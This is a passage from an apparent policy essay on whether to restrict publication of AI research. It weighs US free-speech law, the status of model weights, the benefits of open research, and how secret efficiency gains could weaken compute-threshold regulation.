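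The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes secrecy in AI look easier than it is. Most nuclear weapons research took place inside government laboratories, whose staff accepted secrecy as a condition of the job. AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries, move between employers, and have commercial reasons to look for the same improvements.

### Free speech, open research and hidden risk

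American courts are very reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A ban on papers about training methods would face the same reluctance, and the government would have a much weaker claim of immediate danger.

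It is less certain whether model weights count as speech, because they are billions of numbers that a computer runs and no person reads. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Conditions on government funding and confidentiality agreements with employees are legally safer, but they cover only those who accept them.

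Controls on publishing would also sacrifice benefits of open research. Outside researchers can examine a published model for hidden flaws and repeat a company's safety tests, and small developers can compete without rediscovering every method. Barnett's study was possible only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their training in detail. Publishing weights and safety findings brings much more benefit than publishing the latest improvement in training efficiency, so a narrow control on efficiency improvements would sacrifice less than a general ban on publishing.

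Secrecy can also undermine the compute thresholds it is supposed to protect. Suppose a company finds a training method that is ten times more efficient and tells nobody. It can then use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken 10^26, report the true number, and stay below the American threshold. A regulator who relies on published research would underestimate what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

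Without a reporting requirement, rules that encourage companies to keep their algorithms secret would also hide them from the government. A law could require large developers to report major efficiency gains to a regulator in confidence, along with the scale at which they measured them. The regulator would then become another target for spies, and companies would need protection against officials passing their methods to competitors.
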